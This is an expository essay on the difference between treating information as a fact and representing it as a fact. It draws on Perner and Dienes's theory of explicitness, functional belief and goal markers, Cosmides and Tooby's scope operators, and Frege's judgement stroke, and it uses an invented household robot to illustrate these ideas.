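# Treating something as a fact and knowing that it is a fact: functional markers and explicit representation

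## Background: what a representation of a fact states and what it leaves to use

Cognitive psychology and the philosophy of mind distinguish using information as a fact from knowing that it is a fact. A person, an animal or a machine uses information as a fact by relying on it in reasoning and action. Knowing that it is a fact seems to also require some way of representing that the information is true, rather than false, made up or merely possible. The psychologists Zoltan Dienes, at the University of Sussex, and Josef Perner, at the University of Salzburg, drew roughly this distinction at the end of the 1990s. It was part of a theory of implicit and explicit knowledge that they hoped would be useful for research on memory, perception, learning and child development.

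The plainest example in *Deconstructing RTK* (Perner and Dienes, 1999) is a calculator. Given the equation y = 2x + 1 and the value x = 5, it correctly returns 11, and it does as well with other values of x. So it has knowledge of a sort about how y depends on x. But it could not pretend that the answer is 12 or say how confident it is in 11. Either would require representing the answer as something that might or might not be true, and the calculator can only produce the answer.

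The example came up because two commentators, Alibali and Koedinger, had asked what anybody gains by thinking of procedural knowledge as a "fact". Perner and Dienes thought the question rested on a misreading. Nobody disputes the fact that the calculator contains a procedure, but Perner and Dienes were asking whether the calculator's knowledge represents the dependence of y on x as a fact. They answered that it does not.

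### Beliefs and desires as uses of a representation

Philosophers commonly analyze the sentence "I know that this is a cat" into a person, a proposition (something that can be true or false, here that this is a cat) and an attitude, which is the relation between the person and the proposition. A person can also wish, guess or suppose for the sake of argument that this is a cat. The representational theory of mind, which Jerry Fodor and Hartry Field defended in 1978, is a proposal about how a physical creature can have attitudes. In this theory, the creature has an internal representation of the proposition, and what the creature does with it (the representation's functional role) determines which attitude the creature has.

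Dienes and Perner (1998), in *A theory of implicit and explicit knowledge*, use the example of the representation "this is a cat". If a thinker uses it to reflect how the world is, the thinker has knowledge, or at least a belief. If the thinker uses the same representation to specify how the world should become, it is a goal. Writers on the subject often describe this difference with the metaphor of boxes. A representation in the belief box (also called the knowledge box or, in computer science, the data base) guides reasoning and action as information, while one in the goal box guides action toward making it true. Saying that a proposition is in the belief box means only that the system uses it as true, wherever and however the system stores it.

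The representation states its content, that this is a cat. It does not state that this content is believed, since the words (or whatever serves as words) would be the same in the goal box. The representation is a belief because of how it is used.

Knowledge in the everyday sense requires a little more than belief. According to Dienes and Perner, the system must have the representation, the representation must be accurate, the system must use it as an accurate reflection of reality, and it must have come about through a generally reliable process such as sight, not by luck. They add that cognitive scientists usually drop the accuracy requirement, because otherwise Newton's laws would not count as knowledge. A system can meet all of these conditions without representing any of them. In a later paper, *When knowledge is unconscious because of conscious knowledge and vice versa*, they state this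 directly: a state can be knowledge because the system takes it as true and acts on it, even if nothing in the system changes according to whether the state is knowledge.

Perner and Dienes use the representational theory but do not share Fodor's further view that thought has the form of a language. They explain that they added the theory while revising their article, to give readers a familiar vocabulary. They count connection weights in a neural network as representations, provided that the weights have the function of covarying with something in the world.

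### When a representation is explicit

The test for explicitness rests on that proviso about function. In *The metacognitive implications of the implicit-explicit distinction*, Dienes and Perner follow the philosopher Fred Dretske in holding that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating. The function can come from evolution, from learning or, as with a map, from somebody's intentions. They appeal to function because a theory of representation has to leave room for error, and correlation alone does not. Suppose a pattern of firing in someone's brain occurs whenever a cat is about, and the same neurons fire when the person sees a skunk on a dark night. If representing were only correlation, the neurons would have correctly detected a cat-or-skunk-on-a-dark-night, yet the person has mistaken a skunk for a cat. If the pattern instead has the function of indicating cats, it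 misrepresents when a skunk sets it off.

A system represents a matter explicitly if it has distinct internal states whose function is to indicate it. Dienes and Perner note that there must be at least two such states. One indicates that the matter is so, and the other either indicates that it is not so or leaves the question open. If something else is part of the representation's content but no internal difference stands for it, the system represents it only implicitly.

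A representation can make part of a fact explicit and leave the rest to how it is used. A device that recognises animals goes into its "cat" state when a cat is in front of its sensors and its "dog" state when a dog is, so the difference between cats and dogs is explicit. When the device works properly, its "cat" state indicates that this particular animal is a cat, but it has no separate state for which animal it is. The honeybee's dance has the same structure. Its angle varies with the direction of the nectar, so direction is explicit. No feature of the dance marks that it concerns nectar rather than water or a new nest site, but other bees still rely on its being about nectar.

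Dienes and Perner want to keep the sense that "implicit" and "explicit" have in ordinary talk about what people say. Somebody who asserts that the present king of France is bald is committed to France having a king without saying so, and we would say that the speaker conveyed this implicitly. What a speaker conveys in this way is a supporting fact, which must hold for the explicit part to serve its normal function. The make-up of concepts is a second source of implicitness. Calling someone a bachelor conveys that he is male and unmarried without mentioning either.

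The psychologist James Hampton (1999), in *Implicit and explicit knowledge*, points out that a bachelor is also necessarily not a vegetable and is composed of cells that contain DNA. This raises the question of whether anyone who uses the word "bachelor" implicitly knows all that. Perner and Dienes reply that a supporting fact counts only if the explicit part needs it to have its meaning, and that the fact about DNA does not qualify. They concede that no one knows how to draw this line in general, and they rely on linguistic intuition. This gap is less of a problem for the part of the theory that concerns facts, because there the supporting fact comes from the use of the representation and is easy to name: if "this is a cat" works as knowledge in some system, then it is a fact that this is a cat.

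Perner and Dienes argue that implicit matters have causal effects, though the causes are outside the head. They are replying to commentators who took "implicit" to mean "without effect". A particular cat triggers the "cat" state, and that cat's presence makes it sensible to say "cat" and smile instead of shouting "lion" and running away. A system can leave a matter implicit as long as its circumstances reliably determine it.

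### From "cat" to "I know that this is a cat"

Dienes and Perner use a game from the philosopher Peter Strawson to find how little a system can make explicit and still know a fact. A player looks at an animal and calls out what it is, such as "cat" or "dog". A listener who knows the game learns from the call "cat" that the animal in front of the player is a cat, so the player has expressed more than the concept of a cat. Yet the game's vocabulary contains only names for kinds of animal. It has no words for this particular animal, the link between the animal and its kind, or the difference between a real cat and a cat in a story. The setting of the game supplies all of that.

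They think that something similar happens in people. An experimenter flashes the word "butter" too briefly for anyone to report it, then asks for some dairy products, and "butter" turns up on the list more often than it otherwise would. Asked which word has just flashed, the same people have no answer. On their reading the flash left behind the bare property, with no representation of any event that had it. (Invite people to guess, and they do better, since a guesser can simply give the first word that comes to mind.)

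Starting from this lowest level, the system can make more and more of what it knows explicit. Dienes and Perner write F for a property, b for an individual, and Fb for predication, which means attributing the property to the individual. In the cat example, the levels are as follows.

| What the system represents explicitly | The cat | What it still leaves implicit |
|---|---|---|
| A property (F) | "cat" | Which animal it is, that the property applies to it, when, and whether in reality |
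| Also the individual and the predication (Fb) | "This is a cat" | That this holds now, and that it is a fact |
| Also time and factuality | "It is a fact that this is now a cat" | That anyone knows it |
| Also the attitude | "There is knowledge of the fact that this is a cat" | Whose knowledge it is |
| Also the self | "I know that it is a fact that this is a cat" | None of the matters above |

The step from "this is a cat" to "it is a fact that this is a cat" matters most for distinguishing treating something as a fact from knowing that it is one. Perner and Dienes call knowledge that stops short of this step factuality-implicit. A system has factuality-implicit knowledge that this is a cat when the animal's being a cat has properly caused the system's representation, the system uses the representation as true, and no internal state of the system has the function of indicating that this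 is a fact rather than a fiction, a falsehood or a possibility.

A system in this condition has no state for "perhaps a cat" or "only supposedly a cat", so it acts on the cat without doubt or hesitation, much as the calculator shows 11.

Dienes and Perner expect many readers to find "is a fact" redundant, as it often is in conversation. They answer by imagining a very simple mind that has only a single model of how the world is, which is how Perner had earlier described the young infant. Such a mind acts on every proposition in the model, including any false ones, so labeling propositions as facts would make no difference. The label begins to matter once a mind has to keep track of how things used to be, or of what somebody has said but may have got wrong. The mind then needs to represent "this is a cat" without relying on it, and to do that it must distinguish "this is a fact" from "this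 is not a fact".

Time belongs on the same level for a similar reason. A system can leave the present implicit because it deals with the present anyway, but it has to represent the past explicitly. To remember that a cat was on the chair this morning, it has to represent the cat's being there as past, or it will expect to find the cat there now.

Knowing that something is a fact is different from knowing that one knows it. "It is a fact that this is a cat" is about the cat, while a representation of the attitude is about the thinker's own state. The latter covers the conditions for knowledge: that the thinker has a certain representation, that it is accurate, that the thinker takes it to be accurate, and that it came about properly. Dienes and Perner link representing the attitude and the self to consciousness through higher-order theories, on which a state is conscious if its owner has a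 suitable thought about it. They admit that people who represent a fact as a fact, but not their own knowing of it, will be hard to detect. Perner and Dienes say in their reply that anyone who represents something as a fact can infer "I know that" when asked, so the question itself may produce the answer.

### Do the higher levels need the lower ones?

Dienes and Perner claim that if a system makes something on a higher level explicit, it must also make everything below it explicit. They argue that a system that can tell whether this animal's being a cat is fact or fiction must have some state for the animal and some state for being a cat, and must be able to put the two together. Otherwise there would be nothing whose factuality it could judge. Making the attitude explicit has a similar requirement, since a rational thinker must judge that this is in fact a cat before it can conclude that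 it knows that this is a cat.

They qualify the claim in several places. It does not hold for what people say in conversation. A person can answer "Is it a cat?" with "It is", which makes only the predication explicit, and the question supplies the rest. The person still has to tell cats from other things, however, and the claim is about what goes on inside that person. They also allow an exception near the bottom of the order, for a system that judges whether whatever is in front of it has a property and has no separate state for the individual. And the order applies only within a single representation. Someone may have the bare "cat" in mind and, separately, the thought "I know some fact about cats". That second thought does not contain the knowledge that this is a cat, explicitly or implicitly.

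That last point also answers an objection from two commentators, Bibby and Underwood. They object that I can know that a stranger has a name without knowing what it is, which would be an explicit attitude with an implicit content. Perner and Dienes reply that knowing that someone has a name is not a way of knowing the name. In the naming game, by contrast, the call "cat" does express knowledge of what the animal is.

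In *Individuals, properties, and the explicitness hierarchy*, the philosopher Alex Barber (1999) gives a better counterexample by reversing the naming game. The players face several individuals. At each turn one of them lights up, and the player names that individual, for example "Anna". Everyone takes this to mean that Anna is lit up, but the player needs no internal state that distinguishes being lit up from not being lit up. The light draws the player's attention, and the player names whoever is there. So the individual is explicit and the property implicit, which the theory had ruled out. Barber concludes that there is no hierarchy. He sees an asymmetry of this kind on one reading of "implicit" and "explicit", but he thinks that Dienes and Perner don't mention that reading and couldn't easily adopt it.

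Perner and Dienes call the example intriguing and partly accept it. It seems to them to work only for unusual properties such as being highlighted, which have less to do with the object itself than with how the players interact with it. Highlighting makes the player attend to the right individual, so the player does not need to represent the highlighting. Being a cat does not direct anyone's attention in this way. Perner and Dienes maintain that an asymmetry remains, because the player must explicitly represent some property of Anna to pick her out.

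This reply preserves less of the original claim than it may seem to. The claim was that a system cannot make an individual explicit without also making explicit the property it attributes to that individual. Under the reply, the system only has to make some property explicit, not necessarily that one. What a system can leave implicit then depends on what its surroundings happen to do for it, and a fixed order of levels looks more like a rule of thumb for ordinary cases than a law.

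A similar objection could be raised about factuality. Suppose a screen shows sentences in a foreign language, and a lamp turns green whenever the sentence is true. An onlooker who cannot read the language says "fact" at each green light, and so represents factuality explicitly without representing the content. But if the sentence means "this is a cat", the onlooker still does not know that this is a cat, only that the sentence is true, whatever it means. Dienes and Perner could therefore answer as they answered the objection about the stranger's name. The upper part of the order, which holds that knowing something is a fact requires representing its content, thus looks easier to defend than the part Barber attacked.

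The linguist Carstairs-McCarthy (1999) objects instead to the use of predication, which he regards as basically a notion from the study of language. He argues that a theory that bases knowledge of facts on predication will find it hard to credit apes with any such knowledge, despite the growing evidence for their social intelligence. Perner and Dienes think that predication needs very little articulation. In their view, a creature must link a predicate to a subject, but the predicate might be an image, and any animal that can bind different properties to different individuals already does enough. If they are right, it is an open question whether animals without language represent facts as facts.

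### Two ways to store "all humans are mortal"

The calculator's knowledge is procedural, which the theory contrasts with declarative knowledge. This distinction comes from early artificial intelligence, where John McCarthy, Patrick Hayes and Terry Winograd wrote about how best to build knowledge into a program. Dienes and Perner illustrate the contrast with the knowledge that all humans are mortal.

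A programmer can put this into the data base as a general statement:

∀x (Human(x) ⊃ Mortal(x))

In words, every human is mortal. The program also has a rule of inference that works for any subject matter. If the database contains a statement of the form "every F is G" and the entry F(b), the program adds G(b). Once somebody enters Human(Socrates), the program finds the general statement, applies the rule and adds Mortal(Socrates).

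Or the programmer can leave the general statement out and write a specialised rule:

Human(b) ⇒ Mortal(b)

The arrow stands for an operation. Whenever the database lists an individual as human, the program adds that the individual is mortal. If a user enters Human(Socrates), the program adds Mortal(Socrates), just as before.

Both programs reach the same conclusion about Socrates, and the second, with its specialised rule, is quicker because it has no large store to search. But the second program does not represent that humans are mortal. Its rule is general only in that the program applies it to every human it encounters. The program therefore cannot examine the rule without applying it. It cannot work out what would follow if some humans were not mortal, or treat the rule's output as a hypothesis and compare it with other evidence. Dienes and Perner observe that negative feedback would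 not fill this gap, because it may weaken the tendency to draw the inference next time but leaves the inference already drawn uncontested.

Declarative knowledge, as they understand it, represents something as being the case, so the general statement does not qualify merely because it has the form of a sentence. They write that it represents the regularity as a fact, provided that the data base has the expressive power for this. In a data base where every entry automatically counts as true, the factuality of the stored sentence "all humans are mortal" is as implicit as that of the specialised rule. They therefore allow a stronger sense of "nondeclarative", for knowledge that leaves even predication implicit, and a weaker sense, for knowledge that predicates a property of something and leaves only factuality implicit.

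Turning a procedure into a statement may take work. Children who can balance oddly shaped blocks on a beam have, in a sense, a naive theory of torque in their way of balancing. In *Making implicit explicit*, Homer and Ramsay (1999) argue that telling such children the theory is not enough, and that they may have to learn new concepts before they can reflect on what they are doing. By contrast, someone who can use the word "bachelor" needs only a moment's thought to state that bachelors are unmarried. Homer and Ramsay infer that Perner and Dienes's theory groups together kinds of implicit knowledge that the mind represents differently. Perner and Dienes suggest that children in cases like the blocks may never convert the procedure. They may instead form and test hypotheses about their own performance, and so end up with a new representation alongside the old procedure. If so, a person can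 have both a procedure and a statement that disagrees with it.

A system might represent that this is a cat, draw the right conclusions from it and act accordingly. Perner and Dienes say that using the proposition correctly in this way is not enough for knowing that it is a fact. They allow that whatever makes a system use some representations as facts and others as goals carries procedural knowledge of the difference, but they require more for knowing that something is a fact. The calculator example makes their view look obvious, perhaps too obvious, because pretending that the answer is 12 and saying how sure one is of 11 are also ways a system might use an answer. A defender of functional role can say that the calculator falls short because it uses its answers in so few ways, and that a system with a richer set of uses would need no further statement that its answers are facts.

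## What a functional marker is and what it knows

In their reply to commentators, Perner and Dienes start their account of functional markers with a system too simple to have any. They imagine a robot whose neural network has learned to find its way through an environment to a particular goal. The network may have stored the layout and the goal together, without separating them. If so, when someone changes the goal, the robot has to relearn much of the layout too, even though the layout hasn't changed.

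Suppose a robot has learned to turn left at a pillar because its charger is on the left. The habit depends on both the charger's location and the robot's goal of reaching it. If the new goal is a door on the right, the habit is useless, and the robot has no separate record of the pillar's location to help it plan the new trip.

According to Perner and Dienes, such a robot makes no systematic internal distinction between beliefs and desires. A system that can combine the same knowledge of its surroundings with different goals at different times needs this distinction. A functional marker provides it, as an internal difference that makes the system use one representation as information and another as a goal. The system may have two separate stores, like the boxes in the philosophers' metaphor, or it may keep everything together and tag each item. Perner and Dienes regard these as different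 ways of implementing the same distinction.

### Signals that describe and direct at once

Many animal signals work without any such marker. Ruth Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, explains why with an example from Elizabeth Anscombe. A list of groceries can serve as a shopping list or as an inventory of what somebody has bought. If the list doesn't match what is in the bag, the shopper has made a mistake in the first case, while the list is wrong in the second. Millikan calls the first use directive and the second descriptive. She argues that some representations are both at once, and calls them pushmi-pullyu representations after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories.

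One of Millikan's examples is the call a hen makes when she finds food. The call brings the chicks to the food, and hens still make it because it has had this effect often enough. So the call is directive, with a content like "come here and eat". But it works properly only if there is food where the hen is calling, so it is also descriptive, with a content like "here's food". Millikan assumes that the call makes a chick run to the food directly, without the chick first forming a belief about where the food is, then retrieving a desire to eat, and then inferring that it should go there.

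Millikan insists that this signal is not a description joined to a directive. Either one alone would be useless to the chick, which would have to combine a pure description with a goal, or a pure directive with facts, before it could act. That takes practical inference, which is reasoning from what one wants and how things are to what to do. She therefore expects that separate beliefs and desires evolved later than these double-purpose signals.

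The chick does well with an undivided signal because going to the food is always the right response. The robot has trouble only when somebody changes its goal. This suggests that a marker is worth having, roughly, when the same information has to serve goals that the system cannot foresee.

Even so, creatures with separate beliefs and desires may still use some representations both as information and as goals. Millikan thinks that human intentions are probably like this. An intention to be in Vienna on Friday helps to get somebody there, and they can also use it as information about Friday when another invitation comes. Storing the same thing twice would waste space. If she is right, the argument from flexibility requires only that the system can keep information and goals apart where it needs to, not that every representation has exactly one marker.

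There is a dispute over whether Millikan's category fits her own theory of representation, which explains what a representation is about by its biological function. Artiga, in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, argues that if simple representations both describe and direct, the core of that theory implies that all representations do, which undermines one of the main reasons for introducing the category. Perner and Dienes also explain representation by function, so the objection might apply to them too. But their case for markers rests only on the difference between a robot that has to relearn its map when the goal changes and one that doesn't, so it doesn't need a theory of content.

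### Changing what a rat wants

An experimenter can look for the same difference in an animal by changing the value of its goal. In the usual goal-devaluation design, a rat learns to press a lever for a certain food. Then, away from the lever, the experimenter makes the rat want the food less, for instance by making the rat ill after it eats some. The rat then returns to the lever, which now delivers nothing, so the rat cannot learn during the test that pressing brings a food it no longer likes. Rats treated this way typically press less than rats that still like the food.

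If the rat's information and attitude were tangled together, as the robot's are, it would have kept pressing until it learned from new experience that pressing was no longer worthwhile. The drop in pressing suggests that the rat kept the information that the lever brings this food and combined it with a new attitude to the food. Perner and Dienes mention the experiments in a single sentence, citing the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson, and write that the results "presumably" show that rats distinguish the information from the attitude.

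Dienes and Perner report in their original article that Heyes and Dickinson required more than this for a genuine intentional action. The animal must represent both its goal and the fact that the action leads to that goal. The experiment is good evidence that a rat has both pieces of information and uses them differently. But a tag that directs each piece to its proper use would produce the same drop in pressing, so the experiment is not evidence that the rat represents one *as* a fact and the other *as* a goal.

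### Why sorting counts as knowledge

Perner and Dienes credit a functional marker with some knowledge. Its main purpose is to make sure that the system uses each representation properly, but in doing so it also sorts representations into those about the environment and those about the organism's goals. Because markers reflect this distinction between facts and goals and govern behaviour accordingly, they represent it.

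The knowledge in a functional marker is very limited. Perner and Dienes compare it to the bare "cat" at the bottom of their order of explicitness, because the marker makes a property explicit (roughly, being a fact) without predicating it of anything. Even when a tag is attached to a particular item, the system has no state with the content that this item is a fact. The tag may look like predication because an observer can see which item it belongs to, but the system just uses the item. The knowledge is therefore procedural, contained in how the system operates.

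In the original article, Dienes and Perner left a content's status as knowledge wholly implicit in its use, but in their reply they allow that a marker indicates this status in a primitive way. Their own test for explicitness gives them reason to allow this, because it requires two contrasting states, and an information tag and a goal tag look like such a pair.

A sceptic could answer that sorting items is not the same as representing them. A railway switch can send freight trains one way and passenger trains another, but few people would say that it represents freight. Suppose a goal picks up an information tag, so that the system treats the goal as already achieved. If the tag's function is to indicate facts, it has misrepresented a goal as a fact. The sceptic would say that it has only malfunctioned, like a switch that sticks. Probably only a decision about how much to require of a representation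 could settle this disagreement. It matters less than it may seem, because both sides can agree that the system has no belief about the item's status.

Perner and Dienes hold that a system has declarative knowledge of the distinction only if the distinction itself comes within the scope of the belief marker. The marker makes a representation function as a belief, but it is not part of what the system believes. To believe that something is a fact, the system needs a second representation, about that thing's status, and must also use it as true.

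Perner drew a similar distinction a few years earlier, in a debate about how people understand other minds. *The Necessity and Impossibility of Simulation* (Perner, 1994) contrasts moving from one mental state to another with having a mental state that represents that transition. Someone can go from "all Italians like pasta" and "Maria is Italian" to "Maria likes pasta" without thinking about how they got there. Perner connects this with the difference between knowing how to reason and knowing that one reasons that way.

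### An illustration: the cup on the table

The following agent is an invented illustration. It is a household robot with a single memory in which every item carries one of two tags, INFO or GOAL. At the moment the memory contains two items:

INFO (cup on table)

GOAL (cup on shelf)

The robot also has a planner, a program that compares the goals with the information. The planner takes the item with the goal tag, "cup on shelf", and searches the information for a match. It finds none, so it searches a list of actions for one that would produce a match. Moving the cup from the table to the shelf would produce one, but only if the cup is on the table. The planner finds "cup on table" with an information tag and starts the action. When the robot's camera registers the cup on the shelf, the robot replaces "cup on table" with "cup on shelf", which also gets an information tag. The planner then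 finds a match and drops the goal.

Unlike the tangled robot, this one has tags and contents that can be changed separately. If the tags had been swapped and the contents left the same, the robot would have reached for the shelf and put the cup on the table. If somebody had changed the goal to "cup in sink" before the robot started, the planner would still have used "cup on table" unchanged.

Yet the robot's memory contains no statement that "cup on table" is a fact or that "cup on shelf" is a goal. The planner responds to the tags, and nothing else uses them. A programmer could add a routine that correctly prints "fact" for every information tag, but the printout would be one more output, like the calculator's 11, and the robot could not reason from it.

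The two tags are not enough when a visitor wrongly says that the cup is on the shelf. If the robot stores this with an information tag, the planner matches it to the goal and leaves the cup on the table. A goal tag would only duplicate the robot's existing goal, and an item without a tag would lie in memory unused. As Perner and Dienes put it, a mind with only beliefs and desires can believe something or want it but can't just think of it (bare properties that it doesn't attribute to anything are a marginal exception). A third tag for mere possibilities would keep the visitor's remark out of the plan, and the philosophers Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich proposed something similar for pretence. The robot would then have three ways of using an item but still no belief about the item's status.

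Now let the robot store records about status among its information:

INFO (*cup on table* is a fact)

INFO (*cup on shelf* is not a fact)

GOAL (cup on shelf)

The tags outside the brackets still determine how the robot uses each item. In the first two items, the brackets contain what the robot takes to be true. That content now includes "is a fact" and "is not a fact", so these phrases fall within the scope of the belief marker.

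The robot can now keep the visitor's claim without relying on it. It can check the shelf later and change "is not a fact" to "is a fact" without changing the proposition. If the visitor's word would lead it to store "*cup on shelf* is a fact", it can notice that this contradicts a record it already has. Before, nothing about "cup on shelf" could contradict anything, because goals normally can differ from the present state of things. With suitable rules of inference, the robot could also find that several of the visitor's claims were not facts and give the next one less weight. It could also use the second record as a premise, for example to conclude that another robot doesn't need to look on the shelf.

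Writing "is not a fact" into a record achieves none of this unless the robot's programs handle the record properly. If the planner searches all the stored information for the words "cup on shelf", it will find them inside the second record, treat the job as done, and stop. The record about status therefore also needs a functional role of its own, which is to keep the proposition from being used like any other piece of information.

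### Strength of activation

Memories already differ in how strongly they are active, so giving every item a tag as well may seem wasteful. Perner and Dienes consider this possibility in their reply to the commentators Alibali and Koedinger, who discussed children who solve equations and whose gestures express a procedure they do not put into words. Alibali and Koedinger explained this with ACT-R, a computer model of human cognition in which stored pieces of knowledge have levels of activation. A weakly active piece may fail to trigger the complex operations needed for speech but still trigger the simpler, better practised ones needed for gesturing.

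Perner and Dienes find this odd, partly because it seems to require that children practise gesturing algebraic procedures much more than talking about them. They also ask how it fits with the suggestion, from a commentary by Goldin-Meadow and Alibali, that the knowledge in the gestures is factuality-implicit. If activation above some level represents that something is a fact, a person could not have a well-practised procedure that they consider unreliable. Explicit knowledge also could not become implicit and hard to verbalise through overlearning, since practice would have made it stronger.

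People have procedures that they distrust. Someone who changed a password last week may type the old one out of habit, even though they know it no longer works. Someone who has heard a new telephone extension once may accept it completely but barely remember it. Practice and acceptance can vary separately, so a quantity that tracks practice cannot also mark what a person takes to be a fact.

The objection does not rule out every graded marker. A system might learn to adjust an item's activation according to how well the item has agreed with the evidence, regardless of how often the system has used it. This activation could have the function of indicating the item's reliability. But it would still be a functional marker in Perner and Dienes's sense, and the system would have no beliefs about reliability until some further state represented it.

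### Tags that limit where information may go

A different kind of marker determines which other pieces of information an item may combine with. In *Consider the Source* (2000), the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby propose this marker to solve what they call the scope problem, which is that humans rely on information that is true only in some places or for some time. For example, !Kung San hunters poison their arrows with the larvae of a local beetle, and a hunter needs to know whether the same beetle lives on the far side of the Okavango and how long the poison lasts on the arrow. Such information does harm when used outside its limits, and inference spreads the harm, much as one wrong entry in a running total makes every later total wrong.

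Cosmides and Tooby imagine that the simplest minds have no protection against this and little need for it. Like the young infant Perner had described, such a mind uses whatever information it has, and when something new makes an old item obsolete, it overwrites the old item without marking it as false. For such a mind, in their phrase, "true equals accessible". They define architectural truth by functional role alone. A piece of information is architecturally true if the system lets it move freely and combine with anything else it can combine with.

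A mind that uses local and temporary information needs what Cosmides and Tooby call scope operators, which are tags that bind a piece of information to the conditions under which the mind may use it. One of their examples has the form "In autumn: the mongongo nuts become edible and plentiful". The mind can store and reason with the whole statement, but it cannot detach the part about the nuts and act on it in spring. In another example, "The statement is false that: anthropology is a science", the first part keeps the mind from using the second as a fact in other inferences.

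The household robot's records lacked this protection. If "is not a fact" works as a scope operator, the planner can no longer find "cup on shelf" inside the denial and stop work. Scope operators also let a mind reason from suppositions. In an example from Cosmides and Tooby, an early human wants to catch a monkey in a tree but sees that it would escape along a branch of the next tree. He supposes that the branch is not there and works out that the monkey would then be trapped. While he reasons, he treats the supposition as true only when working out what follows from it. If he then breaks the branch, the supposition becomes true, and he can use his conclusions from it in any other reasoning.

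Whether such tags amount to declarative knowledge depends on how the mind implements them. Cosmides and Tooby list truth-value tags together with devices that send information to certain processes or keep it from others. A mind that only keeps an item from certain processes has procedural knowledge of the item's limits, just as the robot's goal tag keeps "cup on shelf" out of the information. In "The statement is false that: anthropology is a science", however, the restriction is part of a larger record that the mind uses as true. The restriction therefore falls within the scope of the belief marker, which makes the knowledge declarative by Perner and Dienes's standard.

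The two theories differ most over items that have no tag. Cosmides and Tooby argue that even an adult mind should leave most facts untagged, because storing a second piece of information to certify each one would be inefficient and cumbersome. On their view, the absence of a tag normally indicates a fact. Perner and Dienes disagree, at least for minds that distinguish fact from fiction. Two of their commentators, Nichols and Uller, had suggested a rule that lets a thinker add "it is a fact that p" to any p that it believes. Perner and Dienes reply that this rule is harmless but useless for a mind that separates only facts from goals. They think it would be dangerous for a mind that also marks fictions, because a proposition might appear without any marker and the rule would still label it a fact.

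Treating whatever is untagged as fact is fairly safe if the mind reliably tags fictions, guesses and other people's claims on arrival, but not if tags often come late or get lost. According to Cosmides and Tooby, a mind can also check an item it has used freely by putting it under the operator "It appears that", which lets the mind keep acting on the item while examining whether it is true. If the item passes, a tag for "true" releases it from the restriction, and it goes back to being unmarked. So on their account, a person may explicitly represent that something is a fact only briefly, while removing a doubt about it.

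## Why a statement of factuality cannot replace functional role

If a mind can label a proposition "it is a fact", the label might seem able to do the work of the belief box. A system would then accept a proposition because of what the label says, and nobody would need to mention how the system uses it. An argument that goes back to the German logician Gottlob Frege rules this out. It runs as follows:

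1. Any content that a thinker can accept can also occur in thought without the thinker's accepting it.
2. "It is a fact that p" is itself a content.
3. So a thinker can have "it is a fact that p" in mind without accepting it, and adding it to p cannot by itself make anyone accept p.
4. "It is a fact that it is a fact that p" is one more content, so adding it only repeats the problem.
5. Accepting p must therefore consist in something other than having a content in mind, namely in how the thinker uses it.

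Suppose the household robot stores the sentence "If it is a fact that the cup is on the shelf, the job is done" as information. Its memory now contains the phrase "it is a fact that the cup is on the shelf", yet the robot has no view about where the cup is. Although the argument has the form of a regress, the label "it is a fact that" already fails at its first use, and repeating it after the "if" would not help.

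The first premise is about contents, and it requires only that a content accepted in one mind can occur unaccepted in another. It therefore holds even for the contents of a mind with a single model of the world, which acts on everything in that model and cannot merely consider anything. Such a mind would accept an item with "it is a fact that" added to it, but it would accept anything else placed in the model too. The premise also holds for thoughts that are true whenever someone has them, such as "somebody is thinking", because a confused person could have such a thought and still doubt it.

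The earlier steps show that acceptance is not a further piece of content. The last step, that acceptance lies in how content is used, needs an extra assumption. David Hume, for example, thought that a belief differs from a mere idea in its liveliness, which is neither content nor use. To conclude that acceptance lies in use, one has to assume that a lively idea would not be a belief if it never affected what someone inferred or did. Most people would probably grant that.

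### Frege's stroke and Wittgenstein's objection

Frege met the problem when he designed a notation for logic, which he published in 1879 as the *Begriffsschrift* ("concept script"). Every judgement begins with the sign ⊢. The horizontal line introduces a content that could be true or false, and the vertical line, called the judgement stroke, shows that the writer judges it to be true. Without the vertical line, the writer only puts the content forward for consideration. The stroke stands at the left of a whole formula and never inside it, so when Frege puts it in front of a conditional, he commits himself to the conditional but not to either of its parts.

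Unlike the predicate "is a fact", the stroke cannot go inside a conditional. But Frege at first said that one could read the stroke as "is a fact", a predicate that all judgements share, which makes it look like the label that the argument rules out. He was clearer in *On Sense and Reference* (1892), where he imagines an actor on stage saying that the thought that 5 is a prime number is true. The actor asserts nothing by this, just as he would assert nothing by saying "5 is a prime number".

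*Frege on Judgement and the Judging Agent* (van der Schaar, 2018) quotes a later exchange. Philip Jourdain, prompted by discussions with Ludwig Wittgenstein, asked Frege in a 1914 letter whether he now regarded assertion as merely psychological. In his draft reply, Frege wrote that judging, which he explained as acknowledging something as true, is certainly an inner mental process, but that whether the thing is true doesn't depend on who knows it. A statement that p is a fact is about p's being true, and a thinker still has to acknowledge it as true.

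Wittgenstein wanted to drop the sign. He calls it "logically altogether meaningless" in the *Tractatus* (English text published by the Wittgenstein Project), since it only shows that Frege and Bertrand Russell hold the marked propositions to be true. He considers it no more part of a proposition than the proposition's number is, and adds that a proposition cannot possibly assert of itself that it is true.

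That last remark is close to the conclusion of the regress argument, so Wittgenstein disagrees with Frege less on this point than he seems to. They disagree over whether logic needs a sign for something that is not part of what a proposition says. Philosophers still disagree about this. In *Why Is Frege's Judgment Stroke Superfluous?*, Gustafsson lists Tyler Burge, Nicolas Smith and Wolfgang Künne among the stroke's recent defenders, but argues that the stroke raises a dilemma for Frege.

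Unlike a stroke on paper, a functional marker in a mind directly affects how the marked item is used. Anyone can read Frege's stroke and disbelieve the formula that follows. The robot's INFO tag, however, causes the planner to search the tagged item when it looks for information, without the planner first deciding whether to believe the tag. If the planner first had to accept the statement "items with this tag are information", that statement would need its own tag, and the regress would start again. So Perner and Dienes can call a marker a representation, as they do, only if it works through its effects rather than as another statement for the system to believe.

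### Geach on inference, and Carroll's tortoise

Philosophers often call the first premise the Frege-Geach point, because Peter Geach restated it in 1965. In their *Introduction* to a collection of essays on the subject, Schmitz and Mras quote his formulation that a proposition may occur "now asserted, now unasserted" and still be recognisably the same proposition. Its main support comes from ordinary inference. Someone says "If it rains, the streets get wet", then "It rains", and concludes that the streets get wet. The speaker asserts "it rains" only the second time, but it has to mean the same both times, or the conclusion would not follow.

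Not every compound sentence illustrates the point. Schmitz and Mras observe that someone who says "It rained and the streets got wet" seems to have asserted both halves. But the regress argument needs only some settings in which a content occurs unasserted, and "if" provides one.

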